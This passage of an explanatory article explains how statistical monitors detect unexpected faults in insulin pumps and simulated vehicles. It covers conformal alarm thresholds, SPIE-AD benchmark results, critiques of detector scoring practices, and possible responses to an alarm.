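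The change can become dangerous later. Suppose a partial blockage is the cause, and the patient, at 130 mg/dL, takes 2 units expecting to reach 80. If the blockage has just cleared, the dose lowers glucose to 30 instead.

The estimate in the example took three quiet evenings. A faster monitor has to estimate the coefficients while food and exercise are also changing glucose, which makes the estimates less certain.

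### Setting the alarm

Estimated coefficients always vary a little, so the monitor needs a threshold. Conformal inference, the method behind some failure detectors for robots, provides one without assuming that the variation follows a bell curve. The engineers calculate a score for each of n normal stretches of data, such as the percentage by which S differs from its approved value. For a false-alarm rate α, they sort the scores and take the one at position

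k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of at most 5%.

This reasoning requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. Time series seldom meet this condition, and *Conformal prediction for multi-dimensional time series by ellipsoidal sets* calls the assumption unsuitable for them. Data from patients are even less likely to meet it because patients change over time. Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026), in *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, list meal patterns, physical activity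 and fluctuating insulin sensitivity as reasons why one patient's needs vary.

Suppose the estimates of S normally vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the threshold is a deviation of about 20%. If the patient exercises less in winter and the average falls to 42.5, the share of normal stretches that set off the alarm rises from 5% to about 32%. *Staying Alive* (2025) simulates a larger change, with sensitivity falling by 40% over a year, but notes that real changes are probably much smaller.

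Engineers can recalibrate the monitor with recent data or give recent scores more weight. But if the monitor adjusts too readily, it will also classify a slowly developing fault as normal.

The false-alarm rate also applies to each check separately. A monitor that checks ten stretches a day at a 5% rate gives a false alarm every other day on average. Reducing this to one a month requires setting α to 1/300, which takes at least 299 calibration scores, or about a month of data known to be normal.

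### Early tests on insulin, aircraft and a car

A research group at Arizona State University developed this approach over several years. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, applied it to an insulin cartridge fault that held back part of a dose and did not appear in the pump's log. This is a component fault, but a patient's response can turn it into an unforeseen use case. A patient who sees high glucose may report a "phantom meal", one that nobody is eating, to get more insulin. When the delayed insulin arrives, it adds to the extra dose.

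They simulated ten cases in which the fault blocked 20 to 80% of the insulin for 50 to 150 minutes, half of them with a phantom meal. Their method flagged all ten while glucose was still above 70 mg/dL. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, at least seven times the upper limit of 0.0376.

The calibration was much weaker than that margin suggests because it used only six scores. The standard formula needs at least 19 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. Maity and colleagues used an interval reaching slightly beyond their lowest and highest scores, which guarantees only that no more than two in seven normal runs, or 29%, will fall outside it. This didn't matter in the simulation because the normal and faulty runs were so far apart. But all the normal runs came from one set of simulator settings, and a real patient's ordinary variation would narrow that gap.

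*Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) extended the method to a simulated aircraft and a simulated car. The aircraft had a conventional pitch controller, and the researchers falsified its angle-of-attack readings. The method detected nine of the ten errors and missed the tenth, whose score of 0.11 was just inside the limit. In the car, a programming error weakened the automatic braking, and the method detected it in all 11 runs.

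The aircraft test was meant to represent the MCAS accidents, but the paper wrongly names the aircraft as a Boeing 787. The simulated controller moves the elevators to reach a chosen pitch angle and has none of MCAS's rules for moving the stabiliser. The result shows that a false reading can change the recovered coefficients of a simulated aircraft, but not that the method would have prevented the crashes. Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes would have been a simpler way to find a faulty one.

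Maity and colleagues counted only the errors their method caught. They call the result a "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of alarms that are genuine. They did not report how often the method raised an alarm on new, error-free runs, which matters because a method that raised an alarm on every run would have found all ten aircraft errors.

### New benchmarks and stricter scoring

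In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, published at ICLR, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both.

They also criticised two common ways of scoring detectors. Some researchers choose the alarm threshold using the test data and its correct answers, which nobody would have in service. Others use "point adjustment", in which a detector that flags one moment of an event gets credit for the whole event. Suppose a 1,000-minute recording contains one 100-minute event, and a detector flags ten minutes at random, one of which falls within the event. Point adjustment would credit the detector with finding all 100 minutes of the event.

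| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Event minutes found | 1 | 100 |
| Event minutes missed | 99 | 0 |
| False alarms, in minutes | 9 | 9 |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Point adjustment makes a random detector look excellent. It also gives full credit for an alarm in the last minute of the event, when a patient may already be unconscious.

Banerjee and Gupta found that simple methods with no training could match or beat the leading detectors when both practices were in use. Without those practices, the leading detectors did much worse on the new benchmarks. The finding is valuable regardless of the merits of the group's own method, because it casts doubt on many published scores.

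Their method, SPIE-AD, does not need an engineer to supply the exact equations. It starts with many candidate terms and keeps the few that best explain each stretch of data. Three signals and their products up to the second order, for example, give ten candidates for each equation: a constant, the three signals, their three squares and three products of two signals. A neural network then refines the coefficients, and conformal inference sets the threshold. SPIE-AD outperformed the competing methods on all eight benchmarks and on six existing datasets. A secondary summary, Papernotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, lists F1 scores out of 100, without point adjustment:

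| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin cartridge fault, simulated | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Aircraft fault "F8Stuck", simulated | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Drone benchmark "UAVEMA", simulated | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Blocked tube in a Medtronic insulin pump, real data | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real data | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The scores on real data better indicate how SPIE-AD would perform in service. Simulated data favour it because the method searches for equations, and a simulator runs on equations. If a detector with an F1 score of 70 raises as many false alarms as it misses events, three in ten of its alarms are false and it misses three in ten events. The method's ability to detect unexpected human behaviour remains largely untested, because most of the benchmarks concern faults, attacks or medical events. A phantom-meal benchmark is an exception.

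Engineers can also learn the dynamics without choosing equations, though changes may then be hard to detect. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested this on two simulated systems that differed noticeably for only a few time steps. The detector caught 60% of the changed runs when given the first 10 steps but about 45% when given the first 20, because the extra steps diluted the difference. An insulin monitor has the same difficulty detecting a brief change, such as an hour of exercise, in a longer stretch of data.

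### Whether the data really stay the same

Out-of-distribution detection raises an alarm when data look unlike the training data. Banerjee and Gupta argue that it is unsuitable for detecting unknown unknowns. They define this term more narrowly than most authors do, requiring that the situation be absent from development and testing and that the system's dynamics change without any shift in the distribution of the data.

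The second condition can hold for each signal taken separately, and according to Papernotes, those separate or "marginal" distributions are the ones that the definition concerns. It does not hold for the signals taken together. Suppose that a patient takes one unit of insulin on half of all evenings and two on the rest, and that an intermittent blockage then breaks the link between the dose and its effect:

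| Dose and drop in glucose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, 50 mg/dL | 50% | 25% |
| 1 unit, 100 mg/dL | 0% | 25% |
| 2 units, 50 mg/dL | 0% | 25% |
| 2 units, 100 mg/dL | 50% | 25% |

One-unit and two-unit doses are still equally common, and so are the two sizes of drop. But half of the pairs combine a dose and a drop that never occurred together before, so the joint distribution has shifted.

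Some such shift must exist for any method to work. SPIE-AD calculates its coefficients from the recorded signals, so if the joint distribution of those signals over time were unchanged, the coefficients would vary as before and SPIE-AD would raise alarms no more often than in normal operation. Its success on the benchmarks is therefore evidence against the general form of the claim.

The practical argument for using equations still holds in a weaker form. Existing detectors did badly on these benchmarks, perhaps because they gave too little weight to how the signals change together. A better detector could learn those relations without equations, though it would probably need more data. Equations reduce what the monitor has to learn by specifying which relation to check.

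Out-of-distribution detection is also limited because unusual data may be harmless, as with the robot and the green towel, and because danger may not show in the data at first. A patient who exercises after a meal may have ordinary readings until glucose begins to fall quickly.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the monitor reports that insulin seems to be working half as well as usual. Several causes would fit, and they call for different responses:

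| Possible cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Partly blocked tube | Replace the tube, because more insulin sent through it might arrive all at once |
| Unreported meal | Give extra insulin, minus what the pump has already delivered |
| Snack eaten to correct low glucose | Give no extra insulin, or glucose may fall again |
| Infection | Raise the doses for as long as the illness lasts |
| Faulty glucose sensor | Check with a finger-prick test before giving any insulin |

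The coefficients do not reliably identify the cause. In the two cartridge simulations with the highest scores, Maity and colleagues found that the coefficient V changed most. V relates to food, but the fault was in the insulin delivery. Too little insulin and too much food can produce similar readings on a glucose sensor. Adding a ketone sensor could help, because ketones rise when the body lacks insulin.

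The score also doesn't measure danger, because it uses the size of the change but not its direction. Insulin that is 50% less effective gets the same score as insulin that is 50% more effective, although the stronger effect is usually more urgent because it can cause low glucose within about an hour.

An aircraft's monitor can switch to a backup controller that flies a safe manoeuvre, but an insulin pump has no action that is safe in every case. Stopping insulin helps if glucose is about to fall too low but makes matters worse if the tube is already blocked. Asking the patient about food or exercise is often the best way to find out more, except when the patient is asleep. Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* asked what would return users to manual mode and what fallbacks the system has. Isaacs says clinicians will still have to teach patients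 to recognise a failed infusion site.

Controllers that adapt to the patient make it harder to choose a response. Kashani and colleagues propose one that adjusts its settings from each day's glucose data. In 100 simulated adults, it increased time in the target range by 2% after four weeks and 4% after 17. But suppose a patient spends two months on steroid tablets, which make insulin less effective. The controller gradually raises the doses, and glucose looks normal again. When the patient stops the tablets, the doses are too large until the controller readapts. A monitor that recalibrated along with the controller would treat the larger doses as normal. The monitor should therefore also keep its original coefficients as a fixed reference, and a clinician should decide when to replace them.
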